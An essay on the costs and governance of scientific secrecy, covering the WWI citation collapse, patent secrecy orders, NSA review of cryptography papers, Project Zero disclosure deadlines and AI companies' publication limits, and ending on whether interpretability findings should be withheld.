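The best evidence about science itself comes from the breakdown in communication during and after the First World War, which nobody designed as a secrecy policy. When war began in 1914, foreign journals arrived very late and organisers cancelled international conferences. After the war, scientists from the Allied countries boycotted those from Germany and its partners. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the effects using papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930 and lists of the world's university scientists in 1900 and 1914.

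The share of citations going to recent work from the opposing side fell by about 85%, relative to work from the scientist's own country. Most scientists had probably not seen the newer papers. If they had read them and refused to cite them out of hostility, citations to the other side's prewar papers would likely have fallen in the same way, and they did not.

Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had relied on the best research from the opposing side, such as American biochemists, with those who had relied on the best research from home, such as American biologists. The results imply that the number of papers biochemists published per year in leading journals fell by about 30% relative to biologists. Scientists who lost access also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer new scientific terms. The results held up after adjustments for the war's other effects on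 each field and each side.

Most of the harm came from losing a small amount of excellent work. Dependence on the top 1% of foreign papers, ranked by later citations, reduced output at least twice as much as dependence on the top 3%. The most productive scientists also lost the most papers. If this holds more generally, an organisation could keep many of its ordinary findings secret with little harm to others, but hiding a few of its best ones could do a lot of harm.

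Unlike these scientists, the staff of a secret laboratory can still read open research. That advantage shrinks if rival laboratories also stop publishing. If all the leading laboratories stop, their staff are in much the same position as scientists in 1915.

### Reuse and truth

Citations measure how often and how soon later work follows a result, but not whether the result was true. Patent examiners added most of the citations in Gross's data when they searched for earlier inventions that resembled the new one, so a citation does not prove that the later inventor had read the earlier patent. If a secret result was false, secrecy may have kept others from wasting years on it, but these studies would still count the missing follow-on work as a loss.

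Studies of duplication are also hard to apply to science. Hegde and colleagues found that the most similar US patents overlapped about 2% less after the 1999 law, and Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2019) found less duplication in both the American and European systems. Avoiding duplication is a saving for companies, but in science some of the duplicated work would have been useful replication.

Nobel nominations come closest to measuring quality because experts judged the work, but experts can be wrong. Johannes Fibiger won the 1926 prize in medicine for reporting that a parasitic worm caused cancer in rats, and later researchers found that it did not.

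None of these studies measured errors, so they cannot show directly that secrecy makes research less reliable. But researchers sometimes discover an error when they try to build on a result and fail. If secrecy removes a third of the follow-on work, it probably removes many of those failed attempts too. Nobody has measured how many errors survive as a result.

### Forced and chosen secrecy

De Rassenfosse and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to firms that choose secrecy. The warning applies most strongly to Gross's finding that firms left their fields. Those firms lost their patents and the right to sell their inventions, whereas a company that chooses to keep a method secret can still sell what it makes with it. Voluntary secrecy may encourage research, because a company expects to keep more of the profit.

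The loss to outsiders is more likely to carry over to company secrecy, since people cannot build on a result they have never seen, whoever decided to hide it. The loss might be smaller, because company secrets leak through products, conversations and staff who change jobs, while people under a secrecy order can be imprisoned for talking. But it might be larger if companies hide the results that would help their rivals most.

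The 1999 law let applicants keep an application secret until the patent was granted if they gave up foreign protection, and 8.6% of successful applicants did so. Hegde and colleagues found that earlier publication had the largest effect in the fields where this choice was most common. Inventors therefore seem to value secrecy most in the fields where disclosure helps others most. However, this evidence compares whole fields, and the study could not include the applications that stayed secret because they had no matching European application.

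Gross points out that established firms can benefit when secrecy slows their competitors. Secrecy may therefore be profitable for a company even when it reduces the total amount of invention, so the company's profits are a poor guide to the wider harm.

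## Recruitment and careers in closed research

Secrecy orders drove some firms out of their fields, and individual scientists can also refuse or quit closed research. A secret organisation may fail to attract good people, and its staff may find it hard to develop their skills or prove their ability to another employer. If a whole field is secret, nobody outside it can train newcomers. These problems need not occur together. For example, GCHQ had no trouble hiring Clifford Cocks in 1973, but almost no university could have taught him cryptography before he joined.

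### The price of publishing

Economists measure how much scientists value publishing by how much pay they will give up for it. Comparing salaries at open and closed firms hides this trade-off, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern instead asked biologists finishing postdoctoral posts about all their job offers, and compared the offers made to the same person. Offers that allowed publishing paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less. Only a few dozen biologists had several offers to compare, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

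An average discount also doesn't show how much people differ. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in their rules on publishing. Someone who would take $90,000 with the right to publish and $100,000 without it values that right at $10,000. Many respondents cared little about publishing, and some seemed to consider it a burden.

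*Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014), a later study of more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates, found that some would refuse to give up publishing at almost any price. But over a third of those most likely to look for industrial research jobs would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates required more pay if they wanted recognition from their peers or to contribute to society, and less if they cared more about money.

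A closed employer can therefore find plenty of willing scientists, but they may not be the best ones. Candidates who considered themselves highly able or were training at top institutions valued publishing more. Suppose, in an invented example, that 20 out of 100 applicants are exceptional, and that a ban on publishing deters half of them but only a fifth of the others. Exceptional applicants would then make up 10 of the remaining 74, or 14% instead of 20%. The employer could make up for this loss by choosing carefully or paying more.

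These surveys recorded what people said they would accept, not what they actually accepted, and the candidates rated their own ability. Stern's evidence comes from real offers but covers far fewer people. Both methods suggest that many scientists value publishing, and the surveys also suggest that being closed hurts an employer most with the people it would most like to hire.

### What closed employers offer instead

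*A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) reports that PhD students who prefer industry have a weaker "taste for science" than those who prefer academia. They care more about salary, access to resources and work closer to a finished product, all of which a closed organisation can offer.

AI companies can pay researchers a great deal. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to government employment records. Between 2001 and 2021, the threshold for the top 1% of annual earnings rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 in academia (in 2015 dollars). The earnings of researchers who moved permanently from academia to industry rose by 63% relative to those of similar people who changed jobs within academia.

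This premium is much larger than Stern's discount, but it isn't compensation for giving up publication, since many of these companies let their staff publish at the time. The researchers who moved published 65% fewer papers a year but obtained 530% more patents. Patents are public, so the fall in papers overstates how much of their work became secret.

Government agencies can't match these salaries and have to rely more on interesting problems, good equipment and a sense of purpose. The issue of the NSA's newsletter that reviewed Eurocrypt '92 opens with an account of a summer programme built on these attractions. The programme brought talented young mathematicians to the agency for up to 12 weeks, ideally in the summer before their final undergraduate year. Eight came in 1990, 13 in 1991, 16 in 1992 and 17 in 1993.

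In the first summer, the students had two weeks to learn "decades of classified cryptologic mathematics" and the details of four unsolved problems. They worked together in one room with two of the agency's leading mathematicians, using terminals connected to a Cray supercomputer. By the tenth week they had substantially solved two of the problems. The 1991 group solved three problems and got significant results on four others.

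The organisers wrote this account and had chosen problems they thought students could make progress on. Even so, the results suggest that newcomers could reach the frontier of some secret subjects very quickly, as Cocks had at GCHQ. A closed group that rarely brings in new people would miss such contributions.

Secrecy also made the programme harder to run. The organisers had hoped for more students in 1990, but only eight managed to "stick it out through the processing", which presumably means the security checks. Three of the 1991 students wrote up their work as papers for the agency's mathematics research office, where a future employer or doctoral supervisor would be unlikely to see them. But a 1992 team that tested Golomb's conjecture, a problem about sequences, planned to publish its results in an outside journal.

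Weapons laboratories have found it harder to keep their work interesting. When the Defense Science Board task force noted their trouble recruiting in 1970, the Vietnam War was also turning many young scientists against weapons research. The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2012) reported that the end of nuclear testing had made the work less intellectually attractive to at least some potential recruits. The committee hoped that new, non-nuclear projects would appeal to top scientists.

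The committee heard from staff at every level, and at Los Alamos and Livermore it held public sessions that managers did not attend. It found staff frustrated but strongly committed to their work. Complaints of poor morale mostly concerned the period when new contractors took over the two laboratories, or the layoffs that followed at Livermore. These complaints were about management rather than secrecy, and they came from people who had accepted secrecy when they took the job, so the committee could not learn from them how many others secrecy had deterred.

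### Work that other employers cannot see

Published work is evidence of a scientist's ability that any employer can check, but a scientist who works in secret may have done something brilliant and be unable to show it to anyone. *Reveal or Conceal?* (Wu, 2023) measured how much this matters for computer scientists in industry, using more than 40,000 LinkedIn profiles of people with doctorates from leading US departments.

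Wu first looked at researchers outside the six largest technology firms. Those with a new conference paper were 3.5 percentage points (27%) more likely than similar colleagues without one to change employers in the following year, and 51% more likely to move to one of the six firms.

About a quarter of industry papers describe work that the company is also trying to patent, and these papers tend to be better than average. The patent application normally stays secret for 18 months. During that time, anyone can read the paper, but only the employer knows it thought the work worth patenting. This lets a researcher compare people whose employers have favourable private information about them with people whose employers don't.

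In the first year, researchers with a paper and a hidden patent application were less likely to move than those with only a paper. The pattern reversed after the applications became public. Over three years, the researchers with patents were 13% more likely to move and 35% more likely to join one of the big firms. Wu checked whether they had stayed at first to receive credit for the patent, but US law requires an application to name all its inventors, including those who leave.

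Secrecy can help an employer keep its best people, because rivals don't know whom to approach. The researchers may benefit too, because an employer that knows they are good and doesn't expect to lose them has a reason to give them more time for research. Wu found that authors with hidden patents went on to produce more papers than authors without them, and that the gap was wider among those who stayed with their employer than among those who moved. But other researchers had to wait to join firms that could have made better use of them. In Wu's model of the labour market, revealing patents at the same time as papers would increase total innovation by about 5%.

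That estimate depends on the model's assumptions and covers only a short delay in one piece of information. Someone whose entire output is secret has much more to lose, though a clearance or a famous employer can partly substitute for papers. In January 2018 the Washington Post reported that the NSA had lost several hundred hackers, engineers and data scientists since 2015, many of them to better-paid private jobs. Their new employers evidently recognized the value of their secret work without reading it. Researchers may find it harder to change jobs, because skills like hacking are easier to demonstrate in an interview than a talent for asking good research questions.

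### Where newcomers learn

When Diffie and Hellman published their key exchange in 1976, students had few places to learn cryptography outside secret agencies. That changed quickly. An annual conference, Crypto, began in California in 1981, and a European meeting followed in 1982. Researchers set up an international association at about the same time and a specialist journal in 1988. The association's online archive received fewer than 100 papers in 2000 and about 2,000 in 2023.

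Doctorates in cryptography are hard to count because universities award them in mathematics, computer science or engineering, but we can trace how one generation trained the next. Hellman supervised Merkle, and Shamir supervised Biham, who supervised Biryukov. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, who designed the cipher that became AES, both earned their doctorates at KU Leuven in Belgium, so the NSA now relies on a cipher whose designers trained entirely in open research.

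Nearly all public expertise in cryptography seems to have come from this growth. It is much less clear how much of the agencies' own staff came from it, and there are no public figures on how many of them hold doctorates in the subject. For decades the agencies had managed without academic cryptographers by hiring mathematicians and teaching them the secret parts of the subject. The NSA's summer students show that this still worked in the 1990s, at least for very gifted people.

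The agencies could not do without open mathematics. The organisers of the summer programme worried about the decline of mathematics teaching in the United States and said they were recruiting "for mathematics, not for NSA". Two of the 1990 students went to graduate school after the summer, though they had not planned to. One of them had wanted to join the agency immediately, but the organisers talked her out of it, which suggests that the agency could not teach its recruits everything they needed. The organisers also wanted the agency to build a network of academic consultants.

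A closed field can draw on an open one for basic training, but it has to preserve its specialist skills by itself, which the weapons laboratories have struggled to do since 1992.

AI companies likewise depend on open research to find and train people. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) followed about 150,000 computer scientists. Among those with doctorates, the share working in academia three years after graduation fell from 61% to 47% between 2005 and 2020, while the share at the six big firms rose from 5% to 11%.

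Miserocchi and her coauthors tested whether papers themselves help people get these jobs, using data from a leading AI conference that publishes its rejected submissions and referees' scores. They compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar scores and careers. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a big firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years, and the effect was strongest for students and postdocs.

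Five years after joining the big firms, researchers' output had fallen by about 57% compared with that of researchers who had taken tenure-track university posts. The fall was smaller for AI papers (46%) than for other computer science papers (65%). By a rough calculation, this means about 1,000 fewer AI papers and 2,000 fewer other computer science papers each year. Miserocchi and colleagues warn that this estimate may be too high if researchers write more than usual just before they apply to companies. However, those who moved produced more highly cited AI papers than before.

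Companies can use students' published research to decide whom to hire, but each company bears only a small part of the harm if its own staff stop publishing. If every company stops publishing for this reason, students will have fewer good papers to learn from. Their training would decline slowly, and a company might not notice until it could no longer find the people it needed.

### AI companies and the right to publish

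Apple completely banned its AI researchers from publishing to keep future products secret, but later dropped the ban. Fortune (2016) reports that the ban made some people question whether Apple was at the cutting edge and hurt its ability to attract top talent. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had said the same in November 2016, according to Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research*. LeCun had an interest in saying so, because he was competing with Apple for the same researchers.

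Apple's own account is better evidence. In December 2016 its director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, announced at a major conference that the company would start to publish. According to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016), he said the aim was to attract and keep talented people. Apple stood to gain most from the ban on publishing, but had decided that it did more harm than good. It is harder to say whether publishing improved hiring, because Apple was also spending more on AI.

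In 2016 Apple's secrecy was unusual, as Google and Facebook let their researchers publish. By 2025 other companies were becoming more restrictive. In April of that year the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Some current and former staff told the newspaper that the rules had contributed to departures, and a former researcher called being unable to publish "a career killer". Google DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year. The former staff were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check how many people left for this reason.

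Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024 and wrote that the constraints on what he could publish had become too much. He thought some constraints were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's policy on them. In December 2025, Wired reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that its economic research team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. Both men studied the effects of AI on society, where their findings could embarrass their employer. Their experiences may not generalize to researchers who study how models work.

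Another recent dispute concerns criticism of an employer rather than research papers, so it is not evidence about publishing. In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) relayed a Washington Post report that DeepMind employees in London objected to a contract clause forbidding them to disparage the company. Dozens had joined an internal discussion about it, and one said the clause's purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Google says that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new ones, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The clause could still interfere with error correction if it made former staff reluctant to dispute the company's results.

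The reasons for other departures are less clear. In October 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who, it said, had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). This shows that OpenAI enforces its confidentiality rules, but not that anyone resigned over them.

Earlier in 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, and three other leading researchers left to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research. *谷歌AI人事动荡* (肖, 2026), a Chinese article on the upheaval in Google's AI leadership, offers the journalist's interpretation that DeepMind had less room for such work because it was concentrating on its main models and products. Google's parent company became a founding investor in Discovery Loop, so the researchers seem unlikely to have left over a bitter quarrel about secrecy.

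These reports can't show how much talent AI companies lose by limiting publication. Researchers who leave over the limits may say so, but there is no record of those who never apply because of them. The loss also depends on what rival employers offer. Apple lost candidates to companies that paid well and let them publish. If all the leading companies restrict publishing, a researcher who wants to publish will have to go to a university and accept much lower pay. Each company would then lose fewer people to its rivals, and would have less reason to relax its rules as Apple did.

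## Rules for partial secrecy that have been tried

An organisation can keep publishing and still protect some of its findings by delaying a paper, asking for changes, or first showing it to somebody who might object. The physicists who withheld fission papers in 1940 began with an informal agreement among themselves. The NSA had no such agreement with the academics who took up cryptography in the 1970s. Between 1977 and 1982 those academics received a legal warning, secrecy orders, conditions on their grants, and finally an invitation to let the NSA read their papers before publication.

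### A warning letter and some secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) about a symposium it was planning for October, where several speakers would present new work on cryptography. He warned that the speakers and the institute might be breaking the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own initiative, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982).

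Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports that Martin Hellman, whose Stanford group was due to speak, had already asked the NSA which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. Stanford's lawyer now advised him that publishing was legal, and that the university would defend him if necessary but could not go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students stood on the stage while he presented their work, because a professor would be easier to defend in court. At MIT, Rivest stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper on legal advice, but later resumed.

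The government took no action against any of them. By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional when applied to publications (Foley 2019, *Regulating Contested Reality*). Meyer's letter had briefly delayed some copies of one paper and brought the subject a great deal of publicity.

Secrecy orders had more legal force. In October 1977 a foundation acting for George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device. Six months later the Patent Office told him by letter that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. It did not tell him the reason for the order, how long it would last, or how he could appeal.

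The government withdrew the secrecy order on Davida's patent application in June 1978. Davida's side had not used the formal procedures for requesting this. In *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978), Bremer, who worked on the application, credited the university administration's contacts. The press had also taken up the case. Admiral Inman, the NSA's director, later called the order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had approved it, and nobody was in a position to challenge them, although the material had already appeared in open literature.

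Inman then set up a committee of senior staff to review such requests. The committee decided that Davida's order was unjustified, but it could not agree about a cheap voice scrambler invented in Seattle. Inman asked for a secrecy order on the scrambler anyway, because he thought national security should prevail in doubtful cases. After more bad publicity, a senator asked for a hearing at which the inventors could argue their case. The NSA held no hearing, but the order had been lifted by October. The agency said the danger was "less severe than originally perceived", according to Reason's *Data Privacy*.

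Both inventors got relief within months, and publicity seems to have helped them more than any formal procedure. According to *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate, although more than 4,000 were in force at any given time in the previous two decades. Many covered inventions by the government or its contractors, who had less reason to object. Independent inventors who obeyed quietly would not have appeared in the newspapers, so these two cases probably make the system look easier to correct than it was.

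A later secrecy order shows how little a reviewer might know about the work. In July 1986, Adi Shamir and two Israeli colleagues applied for a US patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing any secret. They lectured on it that summer in Israel, Europe and the United States. In January 1987, three days before the deadline for imposing a secrecy order, the Army had the Patent Office forbid disclosure. Landau reports in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that the Army's evaluators did not know that the inventors were foreigners or that the work was already public. American computer scientists and a reporter telephoned the NSA, and the order was withdrawn within two days. The NSA would not comment, but Shamir thanked its staff for their help.

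### Inman's appeal and the argument over grants

Inman had become director the same month Meyer wrote his letter. An internal panel gave him three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or persuade academics to cooperate. He tried for a law first. The NSA's draft would have created a board that could restrict cryptographic information for up to five years, but it had no real chance in Congress.

In January 1979 Inman gave what he called an unprecedented public address, asking for a dialogue with researchers. He said that some people feared the government had too much power over private cryptography, but he worried that it had too little. The NSA was concerned that published research would give other governments ciphers it could not break, or show them that their existing ciphers were weak. It also worried about American codes. Some equipment from soon after the Second World War was still in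 use, and the agency was designing new equipment to last until 2030. The limits on secrecy of one to five years that the Defense Science Board had proposed in 1970 would have done little to protect equipment used for that long.

Grants were another way to influence research. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much academic work in computing, had agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but reserved the right to ignore objections that came without reasons. This was a poor way to spot dangerous research. The NSA approved the proposal that funded Rivest's work on RSA. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the wording was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Rivest had not yet discovered RSA when he wrote the proposal, so he could hardly have been more specific.

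In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors, that it would not pay for part of his next project. The next day Inman called to offer him NSA money. Adleman did not want it because he feared that the agency might classify his results, and that he would lose his funding if he objected. The story reached the front page of the New York Times, and in December the NSF approved his grant after all.

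The grant required Adleman to tell the NSF if he found anything that might need to be classified, and to delay publication for up to 60 days while the government decided. MIT objected to this wording when Rivest's grant came up. It already sent its cryptography results to the NSA, but at the same time as it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest got his grant in September 1981, after the two sides negotiated acceptable terms.

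Under the condition, researchers also had to recognise secrets that nobody had told them. An executive order of April 1982 similarly made grantees responsible for the first judgement about whether their results were sensitive. An academic without a clearance would find that difficult, as Hellman had discovered when he asked the NSA what to avoid.

### Voluntary review by the NSA

The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group at the NSA's request, with NSF funding. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. According to Diffie and Landau (2002), the NSA hoped the group would recommend legal restraints. The group considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was needed.

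In early 1981 they proposed a voluntary trial instead. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, says it was to last two years. It worked as follows:

1. The NSA announced which subjects it wanted to see, after consulting the relevant technical societies.
2. An author who chose to take part sent a paper to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
3. The NSA returned the paper promptly with any requests for cuts, changes or delay, explained as far as secrecy allowed.
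4. An author who disagreed could ask for the opinion of a five-member committee, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

The plan was voluntary for authors, and the NSA did not have to follow the committee's opinion. Davida cast the only vote against the plan. He argued that a voluntary system could become compulsory, and that banks and businesses needed good ciphers more than the NSA needed to suppress them. He wrote that if the agency wanted an advantage, it should get one "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

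Accounts differ on how many papers the NSA had received by 1982. Foley gives 25 as of March, Landau 35, and Wallerstein about 46. The agency raised concerns about only two. Landau calls the changes it suggested minor, and Wallerstein says everyone was satisfied with the outcome. By January 1988 the agency had received more than 500 papers and would say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had left work unpublished at its request.

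The NSA objected to about 4% of the papers in Wallerstein's count, which covers only papers that authors chose to send. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, which suggests that roughly a third or more went through the review. Anyone who strongly opposed the review could stay out, and anyone who expected trouble might have chosen another topic. The professional societies put little pressure on authors to submit. The Association for Computing Machinery encouraged authors to submit papers but did not ask whether they had, and the American Mathematical Society publicised the NSA's request without endorsing it.

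Advisers to the NSF warned in July 1981 that the scheme was unnecessary and would probably drive American scientists away from the forefront of the field. This does not seem to have happened. Cryptography proposals to the NSF soon rose by 10%, the same as in other areas of theoretical computer science. In 1988 Landau found that the early fears had not come true, although some computer scientists still thought that even voluntary submission discouraged research. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found no sign of a lasting effect.

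The NSA was less satisfied. It feared a "blockbuster" paper, one so far ahead of existing knowledge that publishing it would do serious damage. It disliked that journals received papers at the same time it did, because a journal's referees would have read a blockbuster by the time the agency noticed it. But the agency also benefited, because researchers were sending it their latest work for free.

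Inman recalled that researchers used the scheme for about a decade before it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied, but the National Research Council wrote in 1996 that it was still in effect. They could both be nearly right, since the scheme may have stayed open after most researchers stopped using it. Inman had left the NSA in 1981, so he did not see the decline from inside the agency, but his explanation is plausible. Wallerstein had listed the features that made cryptography suitable for such a scheme: a few dozen researchers who mostly knew one another, a single agency that understood their work, and very few troublesome papers. By the 1990s, the field had far too many researchers for the first of these to hold.

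Inman also came to think he had overestimated the danger. Foreign users adopted strong encryption much more slowly than he had expected, so the NSA lost less intelligence than he had feared. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the decision again, he would ask how quickly the new ciphers could be made available to protect American information.

### A test for restricting research

Cryptography was one part of a wider dispute over scientific openness. By 1982 officials believed the Soviet Union was using open American science to catch up in military technology, and they had made scientists withdraw papers from international meetings at short notice. The National Academies asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, to weigh the loss of technology against the harm done by controls. After classified briefings, the panel concluded that the Soviet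 Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through open scientific communication.

The Corson report recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

- The technology was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had identifiable direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
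- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or any other source was a friendly country with equally secure controls.

If research met all four conditions but did not justify classification, the government could write limited restrictions into its contract. The university would send certain papers to the funding agency and the publisher at the same time, and the agency would have 60 days to ask for changes. The agency could not require those changes, but it kept its legal right to classify work it had paid for.

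The fourth condition rules out the common mistake of restricting people at home when foreigners can publish the same thing. It would have ruled out the Army's order against Shamir, who did his work in Israel. But an outsider could not always apply the test. In 1977 American academics thought they had invented public-key cryptography, and few people knew that GCHQ had it too and was keeping it secret. Anyone judging the third condition would also need to know what Soviet cryptographers could already do. A public test can therefore depend on secret facts, and then the author has to trust the official who applies it.

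President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in September 1985, set a simpler rule for federally funded "fundamental research" at universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Such research was to remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control, the government had to classify the work and could impose no other restriction unless a statute provided for one.

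The directive left little room for the intermediate category that the Corson report had proposed. This helped protect researchers from vague demands, because an official who wanted secrecy had to use a formal procedure and accept responsibility for the decision. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001, but a survey of about 20 universities a few years later still found more than 100 awards with clauses that restricted publication or the participation of foreigners. The exception for statutes left export controls in place, and proprietary research by companies fell outside the definition.

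### Deadlines in computer security

Computer security researchers developed a different compromise without a government directive. Immediately publishing a flaw in a program helps attackers, but telling only the manufacturer may not get it fixed. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds the flaw tells the manufacturer privately, allows a fixed time for repairs, and then publishes.

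Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in products made by Google and other companies, sets the best-known deadline. It gives manufacturers 90 days to fix a flaw. If they do, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. Otherwise, it publishes at the deadline.

In July 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial of announcing sooner that it had found a flaw. Within about a week of reporting a flaw to the manufacturer, it publishes the manufacturer's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline (Willis 2025). The details stay secret, but the public knows that the flaw exists and when the secrecy should end. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows the system still in use in November 2026, with flaws reported to Apple on 30 October due for publication on 28 January.

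The deadline matters because the manufacturer pays for the repair, while its customers bear most of the risk that an attacker will find the same flaw before it is fixed. Without a deadline, the manufacturer can postpone the work with little harm to itself. Some evidence suggests that publicity changes this behaviour. In a 2010 analysis, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that disclosing a flaw made the manufacturer nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. Manufacturers also fixed 351 of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported under its deadline between 2019 and 2021, but there is no comparable group of flaws without a deadline to show how many they would have fixed anyway.

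Manufacturers have often complained that 90 days is too short. In January 2015 Google published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release its repair. The team soon added a 14-day grace period for manufacturers that had already scheduled a repair (*Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy*, 2015). A tight deadline can also encourage hasty repairs. The team later tried keeping every flaw secret for the full 90 days, even if the manufacturer fixed it early, partly to encourage more thorough work (ITPro, *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*). It then added the extra 30 days to reduce the risk of attacks on people who had not yet installed a repair (ITPro, *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*).

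Some flaws take much longer to fix. In June 2017 Project Zero told chip manufacturers about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the processors of most computers. They stayed secret until January 2018 while many companies prepared repairs together. Other researchers discovered the flaws independently in the meantime. Intel told some customers but not the US government's computer security officials, who learned of the flaws from public reports. A group that shares a secret to fix a problem may leave out people who need to know about it.

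People also disagree about who should set the deadline. One objection, raised in the discussion at Schneier's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), is that Google benefits if its announcements reduce confidence in a competitor's products. Half the flaws then listed under the new policy were in Google's own products, which is somewhat reassuring. A court may also overrule the finder's decision to publish. In 2013 Volkswagen persuaded an English court to block a paper on a weakness in car immobilisers, although the researchers had warned the chip's manufacturer months earlier. The researchers published it two years later with one sentence removed.

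### Four differences between the arrangements

The table compares the arrangements by who decides on secrecy, how long it lasts, whether outsiders can check the result while it lasts, and whether the author can appeal. "Outsiders" means people other than the author and whoever is asking for secrecy.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Length of secrecy | Outside checking meanwhile | Appeal by the author |
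|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order | A defence agency | One year, renewable indefinitely | No | To officials; no court had reviewed an order by 1980 |
| Adleman's grant condition | The author flags a result, then the government decides | Up to 60 days, unless classified | No | None in the condition |
| Voluntary NSA review | The author, after hearing the NSA's view | No fixed limit, but a prompt reply promised | Yes, by journal referees | To a committee that could only advise |
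| Corson report's contract terms | The university, unless the government classifies the work | Up to 60 days for comments | Yes, by journal referees | Not needed unless the work is classified |
| 1985 directive | The government, by classifying | None, unless classified | Yes, unless classified | None in the directive |
| Project Zero's deadline | The finder | 90 days, usually plus 30 after a repair | Rarely | Not needed; the manufacturer may ask for more time |

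Time limits work best when nobody has to act to end the secrecy. Project Zero publishes when its deadline passes, whether or not the manufacturer replies. Secrecy orders now also end after a year unless an agency renews them, but renewing one takes little effort. From 1951 to 1979, agencies did not have to renew orders at all because a declared national emergency was in effect, and an order could remain in force for decades without anyone reconsidering it.

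A short delay in publication does little harm to error correction if referees can read the paper in the meantime, as they could under the NSA's voluntary review. Before a software disclosure deadline passes, usually only the manufacturer can check the finder's claim, and it has a motive to play down the problem. But the finder can often supply a program that demonstrates the flaw, which makes the claim easy to test. A wrong theory in a secret patent application might never be tested this way.

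Disclosure deadlines for software flaws also depend on someone being able to remove the danger. Once users have installed a fix, attackers gain much less from reading about the flaw, so 120 days of secrecy can be enough. Nobody could stop foreign governments from wanting better ciphers, and replacing the NSA's equipment would have taken decades. A deadline would therefore have delayed the harm the agency feared but not prevented it.

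In every arrangement, the person who decides also has a stake in the outcome. A defence agency is more likely to be blamed for a leak than for a discovery that never happens, and a researcher gets credit only for work that others can read. The study group's appeal committee came closest to a neutral judge, since the president's science adviser chose most of its members, but both the NSA and the author were free to ignore it.

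## Which lessons apply to interpretability findings kept inside companies

Officials who wanted to restrict cryptography could point to a specific harm, losing the ability to read foreign messages. People who want to withhold interpretability findings point to two possible harms. A finding might help developers build more capable AI before anyone knows how to control it, and a published safety test might end up in the training data of the models it is meant to test.

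### The case for withholding

Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, supported interpretability research but did not think all of it should stay open indefinitely, because someone who understands how a model works may also see how to make it more powerful. Soares, who works at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights and that closing it would have stunted its growth. But he expected the field to find serious capability improvements before it became good enough to make AI safe, and he wanted researchers to start working privately before they found them. They could still share results across organisations, in a network whose members promised not to use them to build more capable systems. He thought it much more important to stop publishing work that directly makes AI more capable.

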